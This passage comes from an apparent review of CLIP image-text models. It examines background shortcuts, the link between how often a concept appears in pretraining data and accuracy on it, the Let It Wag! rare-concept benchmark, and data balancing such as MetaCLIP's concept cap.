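The second part is the shortcut. In an invented corpus, 60% of polar bear images show snow and 5% show grass, compared with 3% and 40% of brown bear images. Snow then adds ln(60/3) = 3.0 to the margin of "polar bear" over "brown bear", and grass adds ln(5/40) = −2.1. If a distant, pale bear's shape and colour are about five times as likely for a polar bear as for a brown bear, this object evidence adds about ln(5) = 1.6.

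| Photo of a polar bear | Object evidence | Background | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, on snow | +1.6 | +3.0 | +4.6 | polar bear |
| Distant, on grass | +1.6 | −2.1 | −0.5 | brown bear |
| Close and clear, on grass | +5.0 | −2.1 | +2.9 | polar bear |

At a temperature of 0.01, the deciding margin of −0.5 corresponds to a difference of only 0.005 in cosine similarity. The clear photo gets the correct label even with the same background, which may be why the model Wang and colleagues tested still recognised most polar bears on grass.

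Using the background this way is sensible for images like those in the corpus. If the two species were equally common in the corpus, 62% of bears on grass with this ambiguous appearance would be brown bears. The policy fails on test sets where polar bears stand on grass much more often than they do on the web. More data of the same kind would make the model's estimate of the background term more accurate without making the term smaller. It could still reduce errors by improving the evidence from the object itself.

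The same arithmetic explains why false alarms are harder to predict than misses. An empty snowfield contains no bear, which counts against both bear classes, so the snow easily puts "polar bear" ahead of "brown bear". But if the class list also includes "snowplow", and 90% of snowplow images show snow, the background favours "snowplow" over "polar bear" by ln(90/60) = 0.4, and "polar bear" may never come out on top. The absence of a snowplow also counts against "snowplow", so the result depends on which class's score drops less when its object is missing.

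The independence assumption does not hold in real photos. For example, if most polar bears photographed on grass live in zoos, photographers may stand closer to them, so part of the apparent background effect would come from the animal's size in the picture.

### Which pairs to count

The background term depends on how often images show snow when their captions say "polar bear", so the relevant count pairs something visible in the image with a word in the caption. Qu and Xie instead count how often two words appear in the same caption, which they describe as a proxy for how often the concepts appear together in images.

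The term also depends on the rival class. It equals the difference between two PMI values:

ln [ *p*(snow | polar bear) / *p*(snow | brown bear) ] = PMI(snow, polar bear) − PMI(snow, brown bear).

A high PMI between "polar bear" and "snow" is therefore not enough to predict a mistake. Snow does not help CLIP distinguish polar bears from arctic foxes if both appear on it equally often.

Reporting bias also distorts this difference when the counts come from captions. If people mention snow in 5% of snowy polar bear photos but in 30% of snowy brown bear photos, the background term falls by ln 6, from 3.0 to 1.2.

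Leaving the background out of captions affects what CLIP learns as well as the concept counts. The usual prompt, "a photo of a polar bear", resembles a training caption that mentions no background. In the earlier example of 10,000 polar bear photos, 9,000 are on snow, and captions mention snow for 5% of the snowy photos and grass for 30% of the grassy ones. That leaves 8,550 snowy photos and 700 grassy ones whose captions mention neither. The ratio is about 12 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the whole set, so "polar bear" without a stated background is associated with snow even more strongly than polar bear photos are overall. *SAGE* (2025) describes the same mechanism for birds. If captions say "a photo of a landbird" and omit the land behind it, CLIP can align those words with land backgrounds instead of the bird's features.

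### Would fuller captions prevent shortcuts?

If omissions encourage shortcuts, fuller captions might discourage them, and Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that they do. Wang and colleagues used the same mathematical model with one assumption changed and concluded that the CLIP objective gives no more protection against shortcuts than ordinary supervised training, in which a network learns from images with class labels.

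Both papers study two classes and two features. The object feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ within each class. The background feature averages +μ or −μ and varies very little. Its sign matches the class with a probability *p* close to 1 in training, but only at random in testing. The encoders are linear, so each multiplies its input by a matrix. The loss is also linear, which simplifies the real one by removing its logarithms and exponentials.

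Under these assumptions, Xue and colleagues show that the score is approximately

Σᵢ Σⱼ *Cᵢⱼ* *uᵢ* *vⱼ*,

where *uᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* in the image, *vⱼ* is the strength of feature *j* in the caption, and *Cᵢⱼ* measures how closely the two go together in the training data. Snow in an image raises the score for "polar bear" in proportion to the link between visible snow and those words. The relevant statistic again pairs image content with caption content.

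Xue and colleagues first assume that captions record everything in the image and that the background is as strong as the object (μ = 1). With σ = 1, the model gives the object a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. It then correctly classifies 69% of conflicting images, those whose background belongs to the other class, whereas a supervised model correctly classifies at most a third. The object gets more weight because the model is trained to match each caption to its own image among others of the same class. The background is the same for nearly every cow on grass, so the model can't use it to tell these images apart, but it can use the individual cow if the caption describes it.

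That is less robust than it sounds. By the same formula, the model is right on 93% of images whose background matches the class, while a model that ignored backgrounds would be right on 84% whether or not the background matched. Even under the assumptions most favourable to CLIP, the shortcut therefore creates a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

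Wang and colleagues keep the complete captions but assume a stronger background, such as one that fills most of the picture. They assume μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, so μ is at least 1.5 when σ = 1. The table shows the error on conflicting images as *p* approaches 1.

| Background strength μ | Error by the printed formula | Error worked out from the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the case of Xue and colleagues) | 31% | 31% |
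| 1.5 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% |

The two columns differ because Wang and colleagues print the background's weight as 2μ*p* − 1, whereas their definitions imply μ(2*p* − 1), and because their proof gives the test image a background of strength 1 instead of μ. The corrected error values are larger, so these mistakes don't weaken their conclusion. The two theorems are two points on one curve, and the disagreement is mostly about how prominent backgrounds are.

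In this model, Xue and colleagues let captions name the object and the background but leave out how each varies from image to image. Accuracy on conflicting images rises the more often captions describe variation in the object, as in "a spotted cow lying down." It doesn't depend on how often they describe variation in the background, as in "a cow on bright green grass." If captions never describe the object's variation, accuracy falls from 69% to 50%.

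The second argument concerns details that also appear in photos of other classes. If every photo captioned "tree" shows green leaves, a model could learn that being green is part of being a tree. Captions that mention bare trees in the background of wolf or ski resort photos can correct this. If a misleading feature is ten times as strong as the real one, and background details are a third as strong as the main object, the formula gives perfect accuracy with more than 3,584 classes, as long as the captions mention everything. With 10,000 classes, captions need to mention each incidental detail about 36% of the time. Below that rate, accuracy is at most 50%. The exact figures mean little outside this theoretical model, but they suggest that slightly fuller captions might not improve accuracy.

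### Experiments and real encoders

Xue and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. In the training data, 99.5% of digits from 0 to 4 had a blue background and 99.5% of digits from 5 to 9 had a red one. As predicted, captions that specified the exact digit made the model more robust to random backgrounds, while specifying the exact shade made little difference. In an experiment with real photos, replacing captions with bare class labels reduced robustness, although they trained only a small network on top of pretrained encoders.

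Wang and colleagues added coloured backgrounds to photos of nine kinds of object, using the same colour for 80% of each class's training images. They then trained an OpenAI model further on these images (fine-tuning) and tested it on photos whose background colours had been paired with other classes in training.

| Training on the coloured photos | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, switched colours |
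|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions name the object and the colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Supervised training | 94.8% | 1.3% |

The colours barely affect the original model, as the likelihood-ratio account predicts for backgrounds that have no link to the classes in the pretraining data. A short period of training on colours linked to the classes creates a severe shortcut, even when the caption names the colour. With a different image encoder, accuracy on switched colours was 0.8%, 0.2% and 5.3% for the three kinds of training, so their ranking isn't stable.

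This result suggests that mentioning the background isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Xue and colleagues. Their theorem shows a benefit only when captions describe how objects of the same class differ, and these captions named the colour without describing such differences. Web captions probably describe some of them, such as breed or colour, but they also contain mistakes. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) treats omitted and misstated content as separate problems, and Xue and colleagues model only omissions.

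Real CLIP models also depart from both theorems in other ways. The proofs assume that inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, up to a constant factor. But a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 numbers, while LAION-400M has 413 million examples. Both papers also state their theorems for an almost perfect match between background and class, although Xue and colleagues note that theirs holds for weaker correlations too. A looser match weakens the shortcut. With *p* = 0.8 and μ = 1, the background's weight drops from 1 to 0.6.

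The simplified loss may matter most. Suppose captions give only the class name, the background matches the class 99% of the time, and σ = μ = 1. The linear theory then predicts that the model is right on about 51% of conflicting images. The optimum of the real loss is the likelihood ratio, in which the background contributes ln 99 = 4.6 and the object only 2 on average, so the model would be right on about 10%. The background's contribution to the likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on how much of the picture it fills, as long as the model can recognise it. If trained networks behave like that, corpus counts are enough to calculate this contribution. If they behave more like the linear theory, a forecaster also needs to know how prominent each background is, which image counts don't measure.

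## Class frequency and class accuracy across existing models

In 2024, three research groups compared how often concepts appear in pretraining data with the accuracy of existing CLIP models. Two reported that accuracy rises steadily with frequency, and the third reported only a weak link for single classes. These results are compatible because the first two groups averaged over many concepts before looking for a trend.

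### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models, each trained on CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M. The image encoders were either ResNets, an older kind of network, or vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into square patches. In a name like ViT-B/16, B is the size of the network (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

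The team used 17 classification datasets and two retrieval datasets. The classification datasets included ImageNet and sets of bird, flower, food, car and satellite images. In retrieval, the model is given a caption and has to find the matching image in the dataset, or is given an image and has to find the matching caption. It succeeds if the right item is among its ten best matches.

The researchers arranged the concepts by frequency on a logarithmic scale, grouped them into bins and plotted the average accuracy in each bin, leaving out bins with very few concepts. The averages rose roughly along a straight line for both kinds of task. In this log-linear trend, accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time frequency grows by a fixed factor. The trend held for three ways of wording the prompt and for counts from captions alone or images alone. It also held for SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of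 CLIP's training method.

The table gives average classification accuracy by concept frequency for four models with the same type of image encoder, ViT-B/16.

| Corpus | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

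The gain from one column to the next varies between 4 and 14 points, so the line is only approximately straight. For the LAION-400M model, the gain averages about 6 points. At that rate, raising a concept's accuracy from 60% to 72% would take a hundred times as many examples, but more than two-thirds of the concepts on the list occur at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the corpora.

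The count alone doesn't determine accuracy, though. The LAION-400M model scored 52% on concepts with at most ten counted examples, while the CC-3M model scored 39% on concepts with more than a thousand. The two figures cover different concepts and corpora, and the LAION-400M counts miss many examples, but such a large gap suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for a rare concept from images of other things. Counts can help rank concepts within one corpus, but predicting the accuracy on a concept also requires knowing how good the model is in general.

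Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. The rarest ones on the list are mostly bird species, dog breeds, aircraft variants and flowers, which are difficult to tell apart however many examples a model has seen. The plots also pool tests of very different difficulty. CIFAR-10, one of the 17 datasets, has only ten broad classes, such as "cat" and "truck", whose names are common words, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them obscure. Some of the trend could therefore reflect difficulty, and observing finished models can't separate its effect from that of frequency.

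The trend reverses for the most common concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M, where average accuracy dips above 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues argue that this happens because many of these concepts have ambiguous or very broad names, and they cite the wider confidence intervals at high frequencies as evidence. However, a long-tailed corpus has few very common concepts, so their average accuracy would be uncertain even if their names were clear and specific. Their examples of very frequent concepts also include "cucumber", "laptop" and "lipstick", which are neither ambiguous nor especially broad, so ambiguity and breadth may explain only part of the dip.

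### The same weak classes in different models

Parashar and colleagues concentrated on ImageNet, where CLIP models average 60 to 80% accuracy but fall below 10% on more than ten classes. One of these is "night snake", which is among the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION's captions. When the researchers grouped the classes by the logarithm of their frequency, average accuracy rose with frequency for models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B. They saw the same trend on eight other benchmarks, including one of flowers and one of pets.

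OpenAI's CLIP and MetaCLIP showed a similar pattern on ImageNet, although the counts came from LAION, which neither model trained on. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the similarity between web corpora could explain this. Visual similarity between classes could also explain it. Night snakes look like other snakes, so a model might struggle with them whatever its corpus contained. If so, models trained on private data would fail on the same classes even if their corpora had a different mix of concepts.

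The problem extends beyond zero-shot classification. LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which answer questions about images, both failed to recognise a night snake.

### Let It Wag!, a test set of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, such as "eggnog", "isopod" and "Kentucky warbler". It contains about 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts, from Flickr and two search engines. They took only images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with the training corpora, then used software to remove outliers and near-duplicates, and checked the labels by hand.

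Some classes in the set are not extremely rare. The median count is below 100, but the average is 1,096, and "partridge" has 9,489 counted examples. The low counts for Scottish terriers and ladles are surprising because both are familiar. They may be on the list partly because the tagging model missed them in the training images.

All 40 models that Udandarao and colleagues tested were less accurate on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, even though they had only 290 class names to choose from instead of 1,000. They describe the drops as up to 20 percentage points, but according to the accuracies they list, 26 models drop by more than that. The drops range from 11.5 to 36.8 points and average about 23.

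The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on Let It Wag! seems to be narrowing for large models. Among high-capacity models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with 1.58 additional points on Let It Wag!. But these models also differ in their training data, and the pattern is less uniform among models trained on the same corpus. The table shows how many points lower each model scores on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet.

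| Corpus | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| LAION-400M | 27.4 | 26.2 | – |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 25.1 | 23.4 | – |
| LAION-2B | 24.8 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 23.8 | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| DataComp-1B | 22.3 | 16.2 | – |

Moving from ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-L/14 barely changes the gap, except with DataComp-1B. The gap is clearly smaller with ViT-H/14, but models of that size exist only for the billion-scale corpora, so it is unclear whether a bigger network would help as much with less data.

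Let It Wag! has the same weakness as the trend plots. Its concepts are rare, but many are also hard to tell apart, and the dataset has no comparison group of common concepts that are equally hard. The drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that CLIP models do badly on this kind of concept, but weaker evidence that rarity is the reason.

### Newer encoders

The three 2024 studies cover models released up to about that time. Several were trained on WebLI, a private Google corpus also used for SigLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP. The WebLI-trained models lose 16 to 24 points on Let It Wag!, and the largest loses the least.

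*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that ImageNet accuracy for a ViT-B/16 with 256-pixel images rose from 76.7% in the previous generation to 79.1%. This average doesn't show whether accuracy on rare classes improved. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-B/16 trained on a filtered version of DataComp have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 75.5% and 76.2%, but their Let It Wag! accuracies are 45.3% and 56.6%.

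*GoldiCLIP* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing a SigLIP model trained on 30 million images with one trained on 10 billion. The larger corpus adds only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but 38.3 points on aircraft variants and 68.8 on car models, with names like "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan". Extra data helps most where the class names are rare, as the log-linear trend would predict. *GoldiCLIP* suggests that models trained on 30 million images perform worse partly because they see a narrower range of concepts, but it doesn't count the concepts to test this.

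Rare concepts also remain a problem for models trained recently on smaller budgets. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 on randomly selected DataComp pairs. It scored 64.5% on ImageNet but 35.5% on Let It Wag!, a benchmark of rare concepts. Checking new models class by class should become easier, since *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* introduces a collection of 128 million web images, each annotated with the concepts it contains.

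### The link is weaker for single classes

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined how closely frequency and accuracy are related across individual classes. They studied 41 publicly available CLIP models, trained on between 12 million and 2.5 billion image-text pairs, and also trained smaller models themselves. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they counted the captions that contained the class name or a synonym. Their counts for LAION-400M correlate at 0.83 with those of Parashar and colleagues.

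The link between class frequency and class accuracy was measured with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. It is 1 if ranking the classes by frequency gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Extremely common classes can't dominate the result, because only their rank matters.

For comparison, they trained ordinary supervised classifiers. The table shows how class frequency correlates with accuracy and with how often the model predicts each class. The test set has the same number of images for every class, so an unbiased model should not predict common classes more often.

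| Training data | Accuracy: CLIP | Accuracy: supervised | Answers: CLIP | Answers: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| LAIONet | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

ImageNet-Captions contains about 450,000 ImageNet photos with their original Flickr text, and LAIONet contains 3.3 million LAION-400M images that match ImageNet classes. CLIP could use all the images in YFCC-15M, while the supervised model could use only those whose captions name an ImageNet class.

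Comparing CLIP with supervised models helps test whether rare classes are simply harder. On the same classes, the supervised models' accuracy depends more on frequency than CLIP's does. Inherent difficulty would affect both kinds of model, so frequency itself probably matters for the supervised models, and CLIP's training reduces its effect.

The columns for answers fit the theory that a class's own frequency cancels out. A supervised model trained on YFCC-15M strongly favours common classes when it names an image, while CLIP hardly does, with a correlation of 0.14 between a class's frequency and how often CLIP gives it as an answer. The most frequent classes are therefore not the obvious candidates for false alarms, where CLIP names something that isn't in the image. LAIONet is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.32.

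Wen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to which classes each model has to tell apart at each training step. A supervised classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, so the common classes are always among the wrong answers. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes, and these change from batch to batch. Supervised models also became much less biased towards common classes when the researchers had them compare images with only a small random selection of classes at each step.

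The correlation between frequency and accuracy also weakens as the corpus grows, which a fixed log-linear trend would not predict. LAION-2B has several times as many examples as LAION-400M, but the ImageNet classes fall in almost the same order of frequency in both, and their class counts have a correlation of 0.99. If the extra data improved accuracy equally for every class, the correlation between frequency and accuracy would stay the same. The weaker correlation suggests that rare classes gain more than common ones, or that other causes of error become relatively more important. The averages in the first table also show a weaker trend for the larger corpus. Accuracy rises by 9 to 10 points with each tenfold increase in frequency for the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, but by only 6 for the one trained on LAION-400M.

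Wen and colleagues found that large models are more sensitive to class frequency on datasets of bird species, flowers and satellite images than on other datasets, perhaps because such images are rare on the web and have little in common with other images. The rare concepts in Let It Wag! include many birds and flowers, so the drop in accuracy on that dataset may overstate the effect of frequency on everyday objects.

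### How averaging strengthens a correlation

A weak correlation between single classes can produce a nearly perfect trend between averages. Suppose that a class's accuracy has two parts, one that its log frequency predicts and one that has nothing to do with frequency. If the correlation across classes is *r*, the first part accounts for a share *r*² of the variance and the second for 1 − *r*². Averaging *m* classes of similar frequency leaves the first part almost unchanged but divides the variance of the second by *m*. The correlation between the averages is then about

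*r* / √( *r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*m* ).

With 1,000 classes in 20 equal bins, each bin holds *m* = 50 classes. If the correlation across classes is 0.3, log frequency predicts 0.09 of the variance in accuracy, and the other 0.91 is unrelated to it. Averaging within bins divides the unrelated share by 50, to 0.018, so the correlation between the 20 averages is 0.3/√0.108, or 0.91. The table gives the result for other values. Its last two columns are rough guides because they assume that log frequency and accuracy jointly follow a normal distribution.

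| Correlation across 1,000 classes | Correlation across 20 bin averages | Variance in accuracy that frequency explains | Chance that the more frequent of two classes is also the more accurate | Of the 100 rarest classes, number among the 100 least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 4% | 56% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 9% | 60% | 22 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 16% | 63% | 27 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 36% | 70% | 39 |

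The values in the second column differ little between weak and strong links. Among the models in Wen and colleagues, CLIP trained on ImageNet-Captions has a correlation of 0.28 across classes, and the supervised model trained on YFCC-15M has 0.64. With 20 bins, the formula gives 0.90 and 0.99, respectively. Someone who saw only the binned plots might miss that the second model depends on frequency far more than the first.

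The published averages follow the same pattern. For each of the ten models in Udandarao and colleagues' study, the average accuracies in the four frequency ranges from 1 to 10,000 correlate at 0.98 or 0.99 with the position of the range. Wen and colleagues also grouped their classes by frequency. As in the other two studies, average accuracy was lower for rare classes, but the standard deviations were large, and many rare classes had high accuracy.

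Confidence intervals around the averages measure the uncertainty of each average, not this spread between classes. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average of 50 classes extends about 7 points to either side, but most single classes lie much further from the average.

Averaging is probably not the only reason the studies look so different. Udandarao and colleagues pooled concepts from 17 datasets, which vary more in frequency and difficulty than the classes within ImageNet, and a wider range usually gives a stronger correlation. Errors in the counts also weaken the correlation for single classes, but they can explain only a little of the difference between the studies. If the agreement of 0.83 between two sets of counts is a fair measure of their reliability, perfect counts would raise a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.33. The true figure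 could be somewhat higher, since both sets of counts rely on captions and miss the same unlabelled images.

### Forecasting one class

The log-linear trend is useful for predicting average accuracy over many classes. Someone planning to use CLIP on several hundred rare plants can expect lower average accuracy than on several hundred common household objects, and Let It Wag! gives an idea of how much lower.

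A forecast for one class is much less certain. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, guessing the average for every class gives a typical error of 25 points. Using frequencies that correlate with accuracy at 0.3 reduces it to 24. Counts are more useful for choosing which classes to test. A tester who can check only 100 of 1,000 classes would find about 22 of the 100 worst by picking the rarest, compared with 10 by picking at random. This takes almost no extra work, but it still misses more than three-quarters of the worst classes.

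Single classes in YFCC-15M can be far from the trend. Wen and colleagues list 29 ImageNet classes that they found fewer than ten times in its captions. A CLIP model trained on the corpus scored at least 50% on 12 of them. It scored 100% on one class with three captions and 0% on another with one. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts with one to ten examples in YFCC-15M had an average accuracy between 20% and 25%, depending on the model. Only eight of the 29 classes come within 10 points of that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted differently. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their search may have missed some captions. "Potter's wheel" had one match and an accuracy of 72%, perhaps because Flickr users describe the same scene in other words.

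Accuracy on rare classes may depend on how many similar classes are on the list of candidates. Wen and colleagues compared each class's accuracy with its distance from the other classes in the model's vector space. In models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs, the classes with low accuracy were poorly separated from most other classes. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, they were close to only a few classes and well separated from the rest. When these models misclassify an image, they therefore tend to choose a similar class.

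"Night snake" fits this description, since ImageNet has 17 kinds of snake. If the class list had no other snakes, CLIP would probably recognise it far more often, even though its frequency in the corpus would be the same.

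## Experiments that change the training data or the class name

Comparing trained models can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other properties of rare concepts, such as their difficulty or their unfamiliar names. To separate them, researchers have retrained CLIP on altered data, shown it some images more often than others, and given trained models new names for the same classes.

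### Removing images that resemble the test photos

A concept with many training images probably has more images that closely resemble the test photos. These lookalikes, rather than frequency itself, could produce the log-linear trend. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates. They removed the 50 million images most similar to test photos, trained a ViT-B/32 on the other 150 million, and counted the concepts again in the smaller set. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still increased with the logarithm of concept frequency.

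The result supports the claim that training images resembling test images don't create the trend on their own. The main text describes the removed images as those most similar to the test sets, but according to the appendix, they were ranked only by similarity to ImageNet's validation photos. Close matches for the birds, cars and satellite images in other test sets may therefore have stayed in the training data.

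Pruning also doesn't change how difficult each concept is. A stronger test would compare the models trained on 200 million and 150 million images to see whether the concepts that lost the largest share of their images also lost the most accuracy.

### Training on generated images

*SynthCLIP* (2024) describes SynthCI-30M, a corpus of 30 million generated images with generated captions. A language model wrote captions about each concept on a list, and the researchers then selected captions so that rare concepts would not be underrepresented. Concepts still appeared together, because a caption about a bird might also mention a tree.

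Udandarao and colleagues found the log-linear trend in models trained on this corpus too, and Wiedemer and colleagues found a similar relationship in image retrieval. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the web's mix of concepts or on how people write alt text.

Generated data still depends partly on the web, though, because image generators are also trained on web images. In another experiment by Udandarao and colleagues, six volunteers judged 360 portraits of public figures generated by Stable Diffusion. They rated the portraits as more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the generator's training captions. If SynthCI-30M's images of rare concepts are also badly drawn, CLIP may do worse on those concepts because the images are poor as well as few.

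### Changing one property of the data at a time

Wen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on ImageNet-Captions and LAIONet, all with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and measured how closely each class's accuracy followed its frequency. The table describes the results in words because the study shows most of these correlations only in plots.

| What changed | Comparison | Link between class frequency and accuracy |
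|---|---|---|
| Caption detail | From a fixed phrase with the class name to the full Flickr title, tags and description | Weaker with more detail |
| Competing classes, in supervised models | From all 1,000 classes at each step to as few as 50 | Weaker with fewer classes, and similar to CLIP trained on fixed phrases |
| Imbalance | Web images with LAIONet's class frequencies or with those of ImageNet-Captions | Stronger with LAIONet's more extreme imbalance |
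| Image diversity | Web images that match the class definition loosely or closely | Weaker with more varied images |
| Scale | Random subsets of LAIONet, up to 3.26 million images | Weaker with more data |

The caption experiment is the best controlled of these, because it changed the captions but kept the photos and class counts the same. It supports the claim that the effect of a given class count depends on what the captions say. This fits the theory of Xue and colleagues that captions help most when they describe how objects of the same class differ.

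The versions of LAIONet for the imbalance and diversity experiments all had about 450,000 images, so dataset size can't explain the differences in their results. The imbalance experiment supports the claim that uneven class frequencies themselves make accuracy more uneven. The diversity result is less certain because Wen and colleagues varied how similar a caption had to be to its class definition, which may also have changed how many images each class kept.

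Accuracy followed class frequency more closely in models trained on smaller random subsets of the data, even though random sampling keeps relative frequencies roughly the same. This experimental result supports the pattern among existing models, where the correlation between frequency and accuracy weakens as the corpus grows.

Training on images outside the ImageNet classes also helps. CLIP's accuracy depended less on class frequency when it trained on all of YFCC-15M than when it trained only on the images that match ImageNet classes. A class's own count therefore understates how much CLIP learns about it from the corpus.

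Wen and colleagues tested frequency most directly by cutting the tail classes of ImageNet-Captions to a single image each, or to none, and varying the number of tail classes from 5 to 500. CLIP models trained from scratch failed on these classes. Models with a frozen text encoder from an already trained CLIP did much better on the same images. A model evidently needs some exposure to a concept, but part of that exposure can come through the text encoder, which here had learned from a far larger corpus.

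### Why limited competition protects rare classes

Training lowers the scores of wrong answers, so its effect on a rare class depends on how often that class is a wrong answer. The table shows this effect for two invented classes.

| Training method | Wrong answers per right answer, class with 1 in 1,000 images | The same for a class with 1 in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all 1,000 classes at each step | 999 | 99,999 |
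| Supervised, the right class and 99 others at random | 99 | 9,910 |
| CLIP, batches of 1,024 pairs | about 1,023 | about 1,023 |

In an ordinary supervised classifier, the ratio of updates that lower a class's score to updates that raise it is a hundred times higher for the rare class than for the common class. In CLIP, the ratio is the same for both, because a caption is compared with images only when its own pair is in the batch, and it is then right for one image and wrong for the other 1,023. This is how training cancels out class frequency, as the theory predicts.

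The second row doesn't explain why supervised models benefit from fewer competing classes. If every class is equally likely to be selected, both numbers fall tenfold, so one is still a hundred times the other. An ideal classifier trained this way would favour common classes as much as before, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

Wen and colleagues suggest that when an image shows a rare class, a short list of competing classes leaves out most of the common ones, so the model can learn the rare class without having to overcome them. In their account, when the image shows a common class, a short list limits how many other classes the model pushes away from it. This limit matters because training keeps widening the margins around common classes even after the model has stopped making errors. Lists of about 100 competing classes gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-Captions, while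 shorter lists reduced the bias further.

### MetaCLIP's cap on common concepts

To build MetaCLIP, Xu, Xie and colleagues changed how often concepts appear in the training data, as described in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023). They compiled 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, and searched for them in the captions of 1.6 billion web images. They found 5.6 billion matches, about 3.5 per caption. Some 114,000 entries had no matches, while the 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches accounted for about 95% of the total.

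The cap of 20,000 works by random selection. An entry *e* with *n*(*e*) matches selects each of its captions with probability min(1, 20,000/*n*(*e*)), and an image–caption pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it:

*p*(keep) = 1 − Πₑ [ 1 − min(1, 20,000/*n*(*e*)) ].

Balancing the matched pool left 400 million pairs. A ViT-B/32 trained on them scored 65.5% on ImageNet, compared with 60.8% for one trained on 400 million pairs from the same pool without balancing. Both models saw the same number of images during training.

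The comparison supports the claim that a flatter distribution of concepts raises average accuracy. It may overstate the effect of frequency, because the formula is also more likely to keep captions with many matches and removes many uninformative ones, such as "untitled photo". More detailed captions helped in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, so part of the gain may come from better captions.

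The cap also isn't strict. Xu and colleagues report that only 20,000 of 54 million captions with "photo" remain, but their algorithm should keep many more. For example, it always keeps the caption "photo of a poke bonnet", including the word "photo", because "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, is rare. Overlapping entries also weaken the cap. Parashar and colleagues point out that "sneaker" and "running shoes" each have their own cap, so the collection can contain too many photos of such shoes.

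### Why the cap leaves pairs unbalanced

Even a strict cap on single concepts would mostly preserve how often one concept appears with another, because a random selection of keyboard photos shows a mouse just as often as the full set does. The same applies to backgrounds. Suppose 100,000 captions mention polar bears and 60% of the photos show snow. If the cap keeps one in five, about 20,000 photos remain, and 12,000 of them, still 60%, show snow.

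According to the likelihood-ratio account, the amount snow adds to the margin of "polar bear" over "brown bear" depends only on the share of each animal's training images that contain snow. Capping the number of images of each animal would therefore leave that amount unchanged.

The real algorithm could slightly strengthen the link. If all the snowy photos had captions that mention snow, and "snow" had 2 million matches, these captions would have an additional 1% chance of being kept, which would raise the share to about 61%.

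*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this kind of curation as a single balancing step on the keywords alone. According to *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), balancing the captions would balance what the images show only if captions and images matched perfectly. That paper's method therefore also groups the images by appearance and takes fewer from the large groups.

Capping pairs directly is impractical for the whole web, since 500,000 entries form about 125 billion pairs, but it is possible in a narrow field. *MicroCLIP* (2026), which applies CLIP to microscopy, caps each combination of a cell structure and a cell line at 5,000. This also lowers the totals for the structure and the cell line, so the cap alone can't separate the effect of pairs from that of single concepts.

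### Showing rare images more often

A cap can only remove images of common concepts. Giving rare concepts more weight requires repeating their images, which can sharply reduce accuracy. Gadre and colleagues used an object detector to balance images in several ways, including by object class, and training became unstable every time. Balancing by the number of objects in an image reduced ImageNet accuracy from 29.7% to 6.8%. They suspect the cause was too many repeated images in the balanced sets.

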